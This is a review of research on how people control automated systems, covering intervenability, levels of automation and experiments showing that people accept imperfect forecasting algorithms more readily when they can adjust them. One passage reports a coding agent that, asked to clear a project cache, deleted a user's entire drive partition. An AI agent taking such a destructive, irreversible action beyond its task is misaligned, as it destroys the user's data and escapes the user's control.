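# Users' desire for control over automated systems: reluctance to rely, loss of engagement, and taking control back

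## What it means to control an automated system

Automation means that a machine or program does all or part of a task that a person would otherwise do. Examples include thermostats, lifts, autopilots, spam filters and programs that write software. A person usually stays involved: someone still chooses the goal, loosely monitors the work and answers for the result. Engineers and psychologists have asked since at least the 1970s how much control that person keeps, and how useful that control is when the system gets something wrong. They first asked this about undersea vehicles, aircraft and power plants, and more recently about AI systems that write text or act on a user's files and accounts.

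### Four parts of control

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) uses automatic parking as an example. A driver who parks by hand checks and corrects the car every 100 to 500 milliseconds. With the automatic system, she picks a space and starts the manoeuvre, and the car steers and moves back and forth. She does not have to sit in it. Whether she still controls the car depends on what she can do at four points.

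Before the car moves, the driver can set limits, such as which space it may park in. She can also adjust what it does while it moves. Herrmann imagines that the car is about to roll onto the unprotected ground around a tree, and that the driver tells the system to steer further away from this particular obstacle, or takes the wheel and parks by herself. She can also stop the car, for instance while a group of preschoolers walks past, and then let it resume. Afterwards she can reverse the result by driving back out, although this won't undo the damage if the car has already run over the tree's roots.

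A system can offer any of these powers without the others. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, reach a similar division by studying failures. They sorted 695 publicly documented incidents involving AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out steps towards a user's goal with some independence, and they treat bounding an agent, stopping it and reversing its work as one capacity at three moments. The interfaces in their incidents gave people a way to hand over authority and almost no way to limit it. A prohibition typed into a prompt, for example, is only one more request for the agent to weigh, and does not physically prevent anything. Reversal depends on what the action left intact. Google's coding agent Antigravity, while clearing the cache of a single project, ran a command that deleted the user's entire drive partition and bypassed the recycle bin, so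 an undo button would have had nothing to work with. (The incidents come from public records of things going wrong, so they cannot show how often such controls work.)

Stopping an automated system can also cause problems. Herrmann describes truck drivers who switch off the brake assistant because cars joining the motorway close in front of them trigger unwanted braking. Some then forget to switch it on again. He contrasts this with a temporary interruption, after which the assistant switches itself back on and signals that it has done so. If an emergency stop forces a slow restart, people avoid using it and let a process run that they would rather have changed.

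### Results and methods, belief and fact

Control also differs in what it acts on. Outcome control lets a user change what a system has decided or produced. Process control lets a user shape how the system gets there, for example by choosing its inputs or its method. A clerk whose warehouse program reorders stock has outcome control if she can change the quantity on an order before it goes out, and process control if she can enter a rule that certain goods no longer count as urgent. She can have either kind of control without the other.

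Research on forecasting covers both outcome control and process control. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) discusses giving people limited control over a model's outputs, and treats this as separate from showing them how the model works. A person can understand a forecast perfectly and still be unable to change it. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews work in which people choose the forecasting model and its parameters. They do not always pick the best model, but they are often good at avoiding the worst. Having the choice can also make them more satisfied and less inclined to adjust the forecast afterwards. So process control may reduce the wish for outcome control, at least in forecasting.

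Perceived control is how much influence a person believes they have, and effective control is how much their actions change what happens. The two can differ. Suppose the owner of an office building disconnects the "close door" button in the lift. A passenger who presses it has no effective control, but she has perceived control because the doors close on their timer a few seconds later and she reasonably concludes that the button worked.

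Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022) write in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* that illusions of control are common in work with automated systems. They add that an illusion may be useful if it keeps an operator engaged, though inducing one on purpose raises ethical questions. In one experiment they describe, participants moved a dot on a screen while a program ignored their wrong commands. When a delay in the game's response made it very difficult, participants felt more in control with this help than when the computer carried out every command. They may have judged their control by where the dot went rather than by how many of their commands were carried out.

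An override can also exist without its users knowing about it. Shneiderman (2020) recounts in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that the designers of MCAS, an automatic flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX, believed it could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and pilots received no training in how to switch to manual override. A pilot who does not know that the system exists has little reason to override it.

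The 737 MAX pilots seem to have lacked effective control, not just the perception of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risk, argues that human intervention protects anyone only if the people responsible know enough to notice that something is wrong, have time to react and can halt or restrict what the system is doing. The pilots were formally in charge but lacked information. In an example from *Human-controllable AI* (2025), a trader lacks time because algorithms trade so fast that they could destabilise a market before any human reacts, which leaves the trader's authority meaningless. An organisation may also keep the right to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services without it.

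### Levels of automation

The most influential attempt to put degrees of automation in order comes from a report on the remote control of undersea vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Their scale has ten steps, which later authors reworded slightly:

| Step | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action |
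| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the person afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer's own decision is to do so |
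| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

Some steps change the person's control more than others. Up to step 5, the system does nothing until the person acts. At step 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action, so a distracted operator who would only have delayed the work at step 5 lets it through. Step 7 removes the veto, so the person can only reverse the action afterward, if it is reversible. Steps 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person finds out.

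A single number cannot fully describe how automated a system is, because the system may do one part of a job alone and leave another part entirely to the person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A designer can then consider how far to automate each stage.

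A route planner on a phone gathers and analyses traffic data with no help from the driver. It then offers two or three routes, which is step 3 for the decision, and does none of the driving, which is step 1 for the action. An airbag is at step 10 throughout, because it senses the crash, interprets the signal, decides and inflates without the occupant. The parking system is harder to place, and two careful people could reasonably give it different numbers. It gathers and analyses its own data, but the decision is split, since the driver chooses the space and the car chooses the path. The manoeuvre as a whole is at step 5, because the driver has to start it. Each turn of the steering wheel is closer to step 7, because the car makes it and she learns of it by watching.

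*Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that Sheridan and Verplank meant their scale to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and never intended it to guide design. Designers and researchers took it up anyway. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), for instance, examines intermediate levels, which other researchers had proposed as a way to keep operators involved and aware of what is going on. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex plants, agree with another critic that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave outside the laboratory. Wang and colleagues use a cruder measure, which is how much an agent completes between one point of human involvement and the next. Its advantage is that it describes the set-up rather than the machine, since the same AI model can run at either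 end of the range depending on how somebody deploys it.

### Can automation and control both be high?

Placing the ten steps on a single line implies that the person loses whatever control the computer gains. Shneiderman, a computer scientist, thinks this assumption has misled designers for decades. He also finds it in the US Society of Automotive Engineers' six levels of driving automation, which run from no automation to full autonomy. He proposes instead a chart with two axes, one for computer automation and one for human control, so that a system can score high or low on either.

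Airbags and pacemakers have high automation and low human control, because they must act faster than anyone could intervene. Bicycles and pianos have high control and low automation, and people like them that way because they want to do the riding or playing themselves. A mousetrap has little of either. Shneiderman argues that lifts and phone cameras have plenty of both. The camera sets the focus and exposure and compensates for a shaking hand, while the user frames the picture, watches the result on the screen and can touch the spot that should be sharp if the camera has focused on the wrong thing.

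Shneiderman's most detailed example is a pump that gives pain medication to a hospital patient. The simplest version drips a fixed amount of morphine. A more automated version chooses the dose from the time of day and from body sensors, which cannot measure how much pain the patient feels. A third version gives the patient a trigger to squeeze for a dose, with a lock that blocks further doses for six to ten minutes and caps the total over one to four hours. His preferred version keeps the trigger, uses sensors and machine learning to choose a suitable dose, and gives the patient an explanation of why there are limits.

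This is a good argument against treating the trade-off as a law. The last pump is more automated than the drip and also gives the patient more control. The comparison with the third pump is less clear. The patient still decides when to ask for a dose but has lost some control over its size, because the software now picks the amount that the patient's squeezes used to determine within the caps. Whether the patient's overall control is still "high" depends on which parts of control one counts, and Shneiderman offers no way of adding them up. He lists objective measures of control and autonomy as future work.

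Part of the disagreement may be about what "control" means. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines it as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and rejects the idea that it means dictating what other things do. By that definition a lift passenger has nearly complete control, because she presses 7 and arrives at the seventh floor. The ten-step scale instead rates control by who selects and carries out the actions, and by that measure she has very little, because the lift manages its own speed, doors and safety brakes. Both descriptions are accurate, but the difference matters when the lift sticks between floors, because her goal then requires an action she has no means of taking.

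*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a recent restatement of Shneiderman's framework, treats over-automation and over-control as separate risks. Shneiderman does not claim that every system should have as much automation and human control as possible, and he gives examples of useful limits on people, such as the interlock that prevents a pilot from engaging reverse thrust before the aircraft is on the ground. He also concedes two difficulties that the chart does not resolve: people lose skills they may need when the automation fails, and they find it hard to stay vigilant when they have less to do.

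### From handing over to taking back

Those difficulties appear only over time, so a chart of a system's features cannot show them. In *Balancing Automation With Designerly Autonomy*, a study of industrial designers who use generative AI, Süner-Pla-Cerdà (2026) argues that combining high automation with high control requires at least that people trust the system enough to delegate real authority to it and have the means to intervene. But a person who trusts the system enough to delegate could, by relying on it, become unable to use those means.

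Research on automation suggests a sequence of three stages. At first, people are reluctant to hand a task to a system they cannot correct, and some avoid an algorithm even when it is at least as accurate as the alternative, a pattern known as algorithm aversion. If they do hand over the task, they have less to do and their attention drifts. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) already described a growing class of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Then the system fails, and the person who should take over is "out of the loop", meaning they no longer follow the process well enough to step in. Pagliari and colleagues propose that a weaker sense of agency is common to all three stages. Sense of agency is the experience of causing one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. They connect its weakening with low acceptance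 of a system, disengagement from the task and trouble regaining manual control.

That sequence is a hypothesis, and each link in it needs its own evidence. People who refuse to switch a system on are usually not the ones who stop paying attention while it runs. An override that persuades people to delegate may also not keep them alert enough to use it.

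## Why people avoid automation they cannot adjust

In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published the experiments that introduced the term "algorithm aversion". Participants earned money for accurate forecasts and had to rely entirely on either an algorithm or a human forecaster, usually themselves. Most of those who knew nothing about the algorithm's performance chose the algorithm. Those who had first watched it make forecasts, and so knew that it made mistakes, were much more likely to choose the human. According to their 2016 follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, this happened even when participants had seen the algorithm beat the human and recognised that it was better on average.

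This finding is narrower than its name suggests, because people avoided the algorithm only after they had seen it err. But most things worth forecasting are partly unpredictable, so anyone who uses a forecasting algorithm for long will see it make mistakes. In a 2009 survey by Vrieze and Grove, which Dietvorst and colleagues cite, only 31% of 183 clinical psychologists used algorithms for clinical predictions. A survey like this can't show whether errors had put the others off or whether they had never tried an algorithm.

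Participants in the 2015 experiments forgave a person's larger mistakes more readily than the algorithm's smaller ones. One explanation, which Einhorn proposed in 1986, is that people assume an algorithm will err but believe a human could be perfect. Another possible reason is that people see algorithms as rigid. According to an earlier working-paper version of the follow-up, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the 2015 participants thought algorithms were better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, while humans were better at learning from mistakes and spotting exceptions to the rule. Someone with these beliefs can accept that the algorithm is better on average and still worry that it will get the case in front of her wrong and that she won't be able to intervene.

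Reviews of the field also emphasize control. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* cites a systematic review that names lack of perceived control as one of five main drivers of algorithm aversion, alongside false expectations and a lack of incentives. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024), a law-journal article, puts agency and control first among the internal factors. If people avoid algorithms partly because they cannot step in, they should choose an imperfect algorithm more often when they can change its answers.

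### The forecasting experiments

The working paper version of the follow-up reports four studies. The version published in *Management Science* in 2018 reports three in its main text and moves others to a supplement. Study 1 is the same in both.

In Study 1, 288 people in a university laboratory saw nine pieces of information about each of 20 real high-school seniors and estimated how the student had done on a standardised maths test. They gave each estimate as a percentile, the student's rank on a scale of 100. Analysts had built a statistical model from the records of thousands of other students, and it used only the same nine pieces of information. The researchers told participants, truthfully, that the model's estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

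Participants earned a $5 bonus if their answers were off by no more than 5 percentiles on average. The bonus fell by $1 for each further 5 percentiles of average error, so participants who were off by more than 25 received no bonus. A participant who submitted the model's answers would earn about $2 at its usual error.

Before the first forecast, participants in three of the four groups made one choice that bound them for all 20 students. Either their own forecasts would determine the bonus, in which case they never saw the model's, or the model's would. The groups differed in what choosing the model meant:

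- In the "can't-change" group, the model's forecasts stood as they were.
- In the "change-10" group, participants could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount.
- In the "adjust-by-10" group, they could move every forecast, but by no more than 10 percentiles.

A fourth group, "use-freely", did not have to choose whether to use the model. Its members saw the model's forecast for each student and could follow it as much as they liked.

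Only 32% of the can't-change group chose the model, compared with 73% of the change-10 group and 76% of the adjust-by-10 group. The groups that could make some adjustments also made smaller errors, mainly because more of their members had chosen the model.

These percentages don't yet show that people care about control. An adjustable model is never worse than a fixed one, since a participant can leave its forecasts alone. If she thinks she could improve even two or three of them, she should prefer the adjustable model for the money alone. Many people think they can improve the forecasts, though they are often wrong.

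The other studies repeated the choice with larger groups, whom the researchers recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks.

| Study | Where the figures come from | People | Chose the model when it was fixed | Chose the model when they could adjust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student test scores, in a laboratory | Study 1 in both versions | 288 | 32% | 73% (change 10 forecasts), 76% (by up to 10 percentiles) |
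| Airline passengers by US state | Working paper, Study 2 | 1,040 | 47% | 77% (change 10 forecasts), 75% (by up to 5 ranks) |
| Student test scores, with three caps | Working paper, Study 3; article, Study 2 | 816 | 47% | 71% (by up to 10 percentiles), 71% (up to 5), 68% (up to 2) |

The airline figures come from Dietvorst and colleagues' working paper. The article's main text reports only that a study in the supplement replicated the laboratory result with a different forecasting task. Participants ranked US states from 1 to 50 by how many airline passengers had departed from them in 2011, with the help of a model that was off by 4.3 ranks on average. The same pattern appeared with a different task and population, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to guessing test scores.

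In all three studies, more people chose the model when they could adjust it, but the size of the increase varied. It was 41 to 44 percentage points in the laboratory study, 28 to 30 in the airline study and 21 to 24 in the last study. The laboratory study had by far the fewest participants, so 20 to 30 points is probably a better estimate.

### Why two percentiles worked as well as ten

In the study in the last row of the table, the researchers cut the permitted adjustment from 10 percentiles to 2, and the share of participants choosing the model hardly changed. This is the most informative result in the series because it counts against the obvious explanations for the other results.

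If people wanted to adjust the model only to earn more, participants in this study should have found an allowance of 10 percentiles far more attractive than one of 2. The bonus was 50 cents, and it fell by 10 cents for each further 5 percentiles of average error. A participant who could move each forecast by 2 percentiles, and guessed the right direction every time, could cut the model's average error from 17.5 to 15.5 at best, and the bonus was 20 cents at either level. (The model might do somewhat better or worse than usual on her 20 students, so 2 percentiles could occasionally earn her an extra 10 cents.) With 10 percentiles, she could in principle cut the error to 7.5 and earn 40 cents.

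Worry about exceptions is no better an explanation. If the model puts a student at the 40th percentile and a participant is convinced the student belongs at the 80th, being allowed to change the forecast to 42 hardly helps.

Participants who chose the model used only part of their freedom to adjust its forecasts. They moved them by an average of 5.00 percentiles when the limit was 10, 2.61 when it was 5 and 1.33 when it was 2. This surprised Dietvorst and colleagues, since people who would have moved a forecast by 5 percentiles might be expected to go right up to a limit of 2. They conclude that people want some control over the outcome, but not necessarily more of it. This leaves open whether people want control for its own sake.

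This conclusion calls for caution, partly because each participant saw only one limit. People who could move the forecasts by 2 percentiles didn't know that others could move them by 10, and 2 percentiles may look meaningful without that comparison. With groups of about 200 people, the study could also have missed a real difference of several points, and the researchers don't rule out a slight sensitivity to the limit. They tested no limits below 2 percentiles or above 10.

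*You're not the boss of me, algorithm* (2023) points the other way. Its 159 participants also forecast students' maths scores with an algorithm's help. Depending on their group, they could adjust its forecasts freely, by up to 30% or by up to 2%. People with more control followed the algorithm more closely. The two results may be compatible, because everyone in the later experiment received a forecast for every student and nobody had to decide beforehand whether to use the algorithm. A little control may be enough to make people choose to use an algorithm, while the amount of control may affect how closely they then follow it. This explanation is a guess, though, because each group had only about 50 people.

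In a further study, summarised from the article's supplement, the researchers tested whether these findings are specific to algorithms. They offered 2,014 people either the model's forecasts or those of an earlier participant, and said that both were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Being able to adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share choosing the algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing the other person from 21% to 41%. The two increases are statistically indistinguishable. So people seem reluctant to commit to imperfect judgement from either a machine or another person, and less reluctant when they can adjust it slightly.

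### After people have seen the errors

In all of these studies, participants chose before they had used the model. They had read that it was imperfect but had not seen it fail, and seeing a model fail was what led people to avoid it in the 2015 research. In the article's Study 3 (Study 4 in the working paper), 818 people therefore made ten forecasts using an assigned method, learned how large their errors were, and then chose a method for ten more.

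Half of the participants had to accept the model's forecasts in the first round. The rest could adjust them, either freely or by up to 10 percentiles. Those who had to accept the forecasts were less satisfied with the process than those who could adjust them, and the two groups that could adjust them were about equally satisfied. When participants chose again, more than 80% of every group used the model in some form, and most of these chose to adjust it. Dietvorst and colleagues take this as a sign that people will keep using an adjustable model after it has made mistakes.

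The study supports this only in part. Every participant could choose an adjustable version in the second round, so there is no comparison group to show how many would have stopped using a model they still could not change.

Among people who had been able to adjust the model in the first round, 30% later chose to use its forecasts without any changes, compared with only 12% of those who had been forced to accept them. Having control seems to have made people more willing to give it up, perhaps because a satisfying first round improved their opinion of the model. The researchers acknowledge another possible explanation in a footnote. Participants who had to accept the model's forecasts made none of their own, so they never learned how badly they would have done.

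### Replications and null results

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen and four co-authors repeated the main experiment with a new task and a preregistered plan. They asked 280 people to predict how many bicycles a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour, based on the weather, the time and the type of day. Demand ranged from 0 to 1,000 bikes, with an average of 190, and the model was off by about 80. When participants could not adjust the model's predictions, 51.1% chose to use it, compared with 73.9% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bikes. This 23-point increase is almost the same as in the later studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, but it is based on only 180 people, because the rest could use the model's predictions however they liked and were not asked to choose.

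Half of the participants also saw six charts explaining how the model's predicted number of rentals rose or fell with temperature, humidity, time of day and so on. Of those who saw the charts, 63.9% chose the model, against 60.2% of those who did not. The difference was not statistically significant, although one might expect people who understand a model to feel less need to correct it.

This is weak evidence that explanations don't matter. With groups of this size, the data are consistent with anything from a drop of about 11 points to a rise of about 18. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to reliably detect an effect on accuracy as small as the one they observed. Participants also saw the charts only once, before they knew they would have to choose, and the charts described the model in general, not any particular prediction. The experiment does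 show that a modest right to adjust had a clear effect in a sample where a one-off explanation did not.

Both experiments gave people outcome control. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, also tested process control, which let users influence how the model was trained. Some could choose the training algorithm, the procedure that turns past data into a forecasting model. Others could choose which factors the model used. Of these two options, only choosing the algorithm reduced aversion.

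The reason is unclear. People who remove an input may feel that they have tinkered with somebody else's model, whereas people who pick the algorithm have decided which model to use. This is speculation, but it fits the finding from forecasting software that people who choose the model are more satisfied and adjust its forecasts less. Giving people both outcome and process control reduced aversion no more than giving them either one alone. Like the two-percentile result, this suggests that most of the reduction in aversion comes from the first bit of control people get.

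Cheng and Chouldechova only partly confirmed the original effect of outcome control, and they stress how hard it was to reproduce. They recruited participants on both Mechanical Turk and Prolific. An earlier workshop version of their paper, *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022), discusses the difficulty of replicating experiments with crowdsourced participants. This difficulty matters for the whole literature because most of the large samples come from crowdsourcing sites. Dietvorst and colleagues turned away 223 people from the airline study for failing a question that checked whether they were reading the instructions, and another 297 left before finishing.

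Some studies found no benefit from giving users control. In a conference poster, *Algorithm Aversion Persists*, Kilburn and Jackson (2025) report that being able to customise a decision aid had no significant effect on trust, while experience with the aid lowered it. One doctoral dissertation tested both process and outcome control in four studies and concluded that the effects of control may be less robust than earlier work assumed. It suggests that information about an algorithm's past performance may matter a good deal. In another dissertation, *A Look into How a Human-In-The-Loop Experience May Alleviate Algorithm Aversion*, Hussein (2021) expected the human-in-the-loop experience to reduce aversion, but participants who had it looked at the model's forecasts and followed them less often than the control group did.

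These results deserve some weight, especially because studies that find nothing are less likely to reach a journal, but they don't cancel the positive ones. The poster's abstract gives no sample size, and a non-significant result from a small sample is weak evidence that there is no effect. The poster also measured trust, not choice, and a person can distrust a model yet choose it because she can correct it. Hussein's participants could consult the model case by case, without committing to it in advance. The effect is best established in the situation Dietvorst and colleagues studied, where people must decide at the outset whether to commit to an imperfect source. A preregistered study of that situation by a separate team has since found an increase of about the same size.

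### When people prefer algorithms

Other experiments seem to contradict the idea of algorithm aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that ordinary people give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm rather than a person.

In their first experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, received a piece of advice and then guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. It was the average of 415 earlier guesses, so the researchers could truthfully describe it to some participants as the estimate of other people and to others as the output of an algorithm. They then measured how far each participant moved towards it:

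weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

A weight of 0% means that a participant ignored the advice, and 100% means that she adopted it completely. If she first guesses 143 pounds, is advised that the answer is 163, and changes her guess to 153, she has moved halfway towards the advice, which is a weight of 50%. On average, participants gave the advice a weight of 45% when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from people.

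The same pattern appeared when people predicted the popularity of songs and guessed how attractive one stranger would find another. Logg and colleagues also asked researchers in the field to predict the results of the attraction experiment, and the researchers predicted the opposite pattern.

The choice of comparison explains much of the contradiction. The weight experiment compared the algorithm with other people. The studies by Dietvorst and colleagues mostly compared it with the participant's own judgement, which people tend to overrate whoever the adviser is. People typically move only 30 to 35% of the way towards another person's advice, when in most cases going halfway would make them more accurate. Logg and colleagues tested this directly and found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. The supplementary study with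 2,014 people supports the same explanation. When participants could not change the forecasts, most preferred their own to those of an algorithm or another person, but 46% chose the algorithm's over their own and only 21% chose another person's.

The two sets of results also differ in whether participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes. Participants in the weight experiment never had. Logg and colleagues point out that in the 2015 experiments, participants who had not seen the algorithm perform mostly chose it, but later papers often cite the work as if it had shown a general dislike of algorithms. Seeing errors doesn't always make people avoid a system, however. In a 1999 study of logic problems, participants still preferred a computer system's arguments after they had seen it make errors.

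A third difference, and the one most relevant to control, is that people who receive advice and then give a second guess keep the final say. They can follow the algorithm fully, partly or not at all, and they decide again each time. Everyone in the weight experiment was therefore in the same position as the use-freely group in the forecasting experiments, so we can't infer from the appreciation results how people would react to an algorithm whose answer they had to accept. For example, a doctor may welcome a program's second opinion on a scan but refuse to let the program write the diagnosis.

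Professionals may react differently from the students and online workers who took part in most of these experiments. Logg and colleagues found that people who make forecasts for a living, including national security experts, relied less on an algorithm's advice than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. They could take as much or as little of the advice as they liked, so being able to adjust it was not enough to overcome their reluctance. Dietvorst and colleagues say future work should test professional forecasters.

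*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on acceptance. This meta-analysis combines 287 results from 136 studies of more than 119,000 people. It defines acceptance as a favourable response, in attitude or choice, to AI as a substitute for a human in some task. Overall, it finds a small reluctance to accept AI, which has been decreasing.

Large effects in opposite directions can produce a small average. If some studies ask people to hand over a decision and others only offer them a recommendation, aversion in the first kind could largely cancel out appreciation in the second. Another meta-analysis that Li and colleagues list, by Qin and colleagues, covers 442 results and instead attributes the conflict among them to how capable people think the AI is and how much they think the task calls for personal treatment. On that account, people would more readily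 let an algorithm forecast bicycle rentals than let it choose their medical treatment, whether or not they could adjust it.

Given the downward trend, experiments from the mid-2010s may no longer apply, since their participants judged a simple statistical model when few people had used a capable AI system. As a rough comparison, 51.1% of the bicycle study's participants in 2025 were willing to rely on a model they could not change, only slightly more than the 47% in the two online studies about a decade earlier. This is weak evidence because the tasks and participants differed, but people may have become more comfortable with AI in general without becoming much more willing to accept answers they cannot alter.

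## Whether people want control for its own sake

Being allowed to move an algorithm's forecast by two percentiles made many people in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments willing to rely on it. This right was worth almost no money, so they may have wanted a say for other reasons. At least three motives could produce this behaviour.

A shop manager might refuse to use a program that draws up staff rotas unless she can edit them. She may think she can catch its errors. She may want the rota to be her own decision, whatever its quality. Or she may expect her staff to blame her for a bad rota, and dislike answering for something she had no part in.

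Changing her circumstances one at a time would show which motive matters. If she wants to catch errors, she should lose interest in editing once she accepts that her edits don't improve the rotas. If she wants to decide for herself, she should keep editing even then, and accept slightly worse rotas or slightly lower pay to do so. If she worries about blame, her interest in editing should depend on who is watching and who gets hurt, and it should fall when nobody will know who drew up the rota. She might even prefer to leave it all to the program, since she could tell her staff that the computer did it.

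Outside a laboratory, wanting control for its own sake is usually mixed with wanting the benefits expected from it. Economists have tried to isolate the first motive by working out how much a person thinks control will earn her, then testing whether she gives up more than that to keep it.

### What people will pay to decide

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Bartling, Fehr and Herz paired people whose interests partly differed. One of them, the principal, had the right to choose between two projects and decide how much costly effort to put into the chosen one. More effort made success more likely. She could keep this right or hand it to the other person, the agent, who would then make both choices. The researchers asked her to state the lowest effort by the agent at which she would hand over the right. At exactly that effort, keeping the right and giving it up should be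 equally attractive to her.

Each option is a gamble, with some chance of a high payment and otherwise a low one. Later in the experiment, the researchers showed the principal the same gambles with no decision right attached and measured the guaranteed sum she considered as good as each. The two sums should match if she had cared only about the payments. If the sum is higher for the gamble she demanded in return for giving up control, the difference is the value she placed on control itself.

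Suppose, with invented numbers, that she values the gamble she faces when she keeps control at 60 points. She agrees to hand over control only if the agent works hard enough to give her a gamble she values at 70 points. She therefore requires 10 extra points to give up control, a premium of 10 ÷ 60, or about 17%. The average premium in the experiment was also about 17%.

This method controls for attitudes to risk, because the same person values both gambles. The belief that one can correct errors is also unlikely to explain the result, since the effort level fixes the odds. But the principal was giving power to a person with their own interests. *Don't patronize me!* describes an experiment by Neri and Rommeswinkel in which people preferred that others not affect their payoff at all. Some of the 17% may therefore reflect a dislike of being subject to another person's will, and it is unclear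 how much of that dislike would remain if the agent were software.

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, measured the value of control where nobody's interests conflicted, by having participants bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. In the procedure described in their 2012 working paper of the same title, students looked at each logic question for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that they, or their partner, would later answer it correctly. The payment rules rewarded honest estimates, and the students didn't yet know what would come next. They then made ten choices between a bet that paid $20 if they correctly answered a certain question of their own and one that paid $20 if their partner correctly answered one of the partner's questions. The screen showed them only their own earlier estimates.

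Suppose a student gives herself a 50% chance of getting one question right and her partner a 54% chance on another. If a winning bet pays $20, betting on herself is worth $10 on average and betting on him is worth $10.80. She bets on herself, giving up 80 cents on average. In another pair of questions, his chance is 10 points higher than hers, and she bets on him. She therefore switches to him when his lead is between 4 and 10 points. The researchers took the midpoint, 7 points, which makes her premium 7% of $20, or $1.40.

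The average limit by this method was 5.97 points, or $1.19. The average was 3.08 points, or $0.62, under a stricter method that assumed a limit of zero for everyone who never gave up expected money. The average bet was worth about $8, so people gave up between 8% and 15% of it to keep control.

People varied widely around these averages. On the stricter count, 45 of the 69 students whose choices fitted a consistent limit had no premium, 18 accepted worse odds to bet on themselves, and 6 accepted worse odds to bet on their partner. Many of the 45 still preferred control when the odds were equal. Of the 26 who faced such a pair, 19 bet on themselves every time. But when one bet's chance of winning was more than 20 points higher, almost everyone chose it.

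Overconfidence explains only part of the preference for betting on oneself. In the published article, participants' own estimates implied that they should bet on themselves in 56.4% of cases, but they did so in 64.9%. The working paper reports a smaller gap, 56.3% against 59.9%, among students who could see their estimates. Owens and colleagues suspect that seeing the odds discouraged people from paying for control.

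Another explanation is that students knew their own abilities better than a stranger's and avoided the bet whose odds they were less sure of. To test this, the researchers told some students how their partner had done on an earlier quiz and how many people had answered each question correctly. The average student's premium did not fall. But the gap across all choices in that group shrank to 0.4 percentage points, because a few students repeatedly bet on their partner against the odds. The group had only 26 students, so the test doesn't rule out this explanation.

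"Control" also has an unusual meaning here, because choosing it only made the student's pay depend on her own performance. Both people took the quiz whatever she chose, so she gained no extra decision to make. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* suggests that results like these come from a wish to be the author of an outcome. It suggests that the same wish explains why a tiny adjustment is enough to make people use an algorithm, since a forecast that someone has moved by two percentiles is partly her own.

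### Agency against better outcomes

The premium experiments involved other people, not machines. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, asked how people weigh control against results when they choose between an algorithm and a human expert. The three experiments had 211, 210 and 210 participants. (The abstract gives a total of 841, which doesn't match.)

In the first experiment, participants imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income and read about one algorithm and one expert. Each offered an expected return of 3% or 21%, and each either gave the participant the final say or moved the money automatically. Participants then marked their preference on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

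The second experiment repeated this with £1 of real money, and participants who had the final say could press a button to buy or to abort. In the third, which was about dating, the algorithm or the expert picked a match with 75% or 95% accuracy, and participants either could turn it down or had to accept it.

| Experiment | Shift towards the algorithm when it offered the better outcome | Shift towards the algorithm when it offered the final say |
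|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Investment of £1 | 2.0 points | No reliable effect |
| Imagined dating | 1.3 points | 1.7 points |

In the dating experiment, people strongly favoured whichever of the algorithm or the expert left them the final say. Their average preference for the algorithm was 5.55 when only the algorithm did so and 2.22 when only the expert did. In both investment experiments, people based their choices mostly on money. They showed no clear preference for humans over algorithms in the investment experiments, and only a slight one in the dating experiment.

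Schaap and colleagues conclude that people weigh control against benefits, and that how much control matters to them depends on the setting. The trade-off seems solid, but the comparison between settings is harder to interpret because the benefits differed in size. A return of 21% is seven times as high as one of 3%, while 95% accuracy is only moderately better than 75%. If the researchers had offered returns of 9% and 11%, control might have mattered more to investors too.

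Control may have mattered more in the dating experiment because people expected to make better use of it there, so these results also don't show that they valued it for its own sake. Most people think they know better than an algorithm whom they would like to meet, and having the final say lets them refuse a bad match. Few think they can predict a share price's movement over one minute better than a professional.

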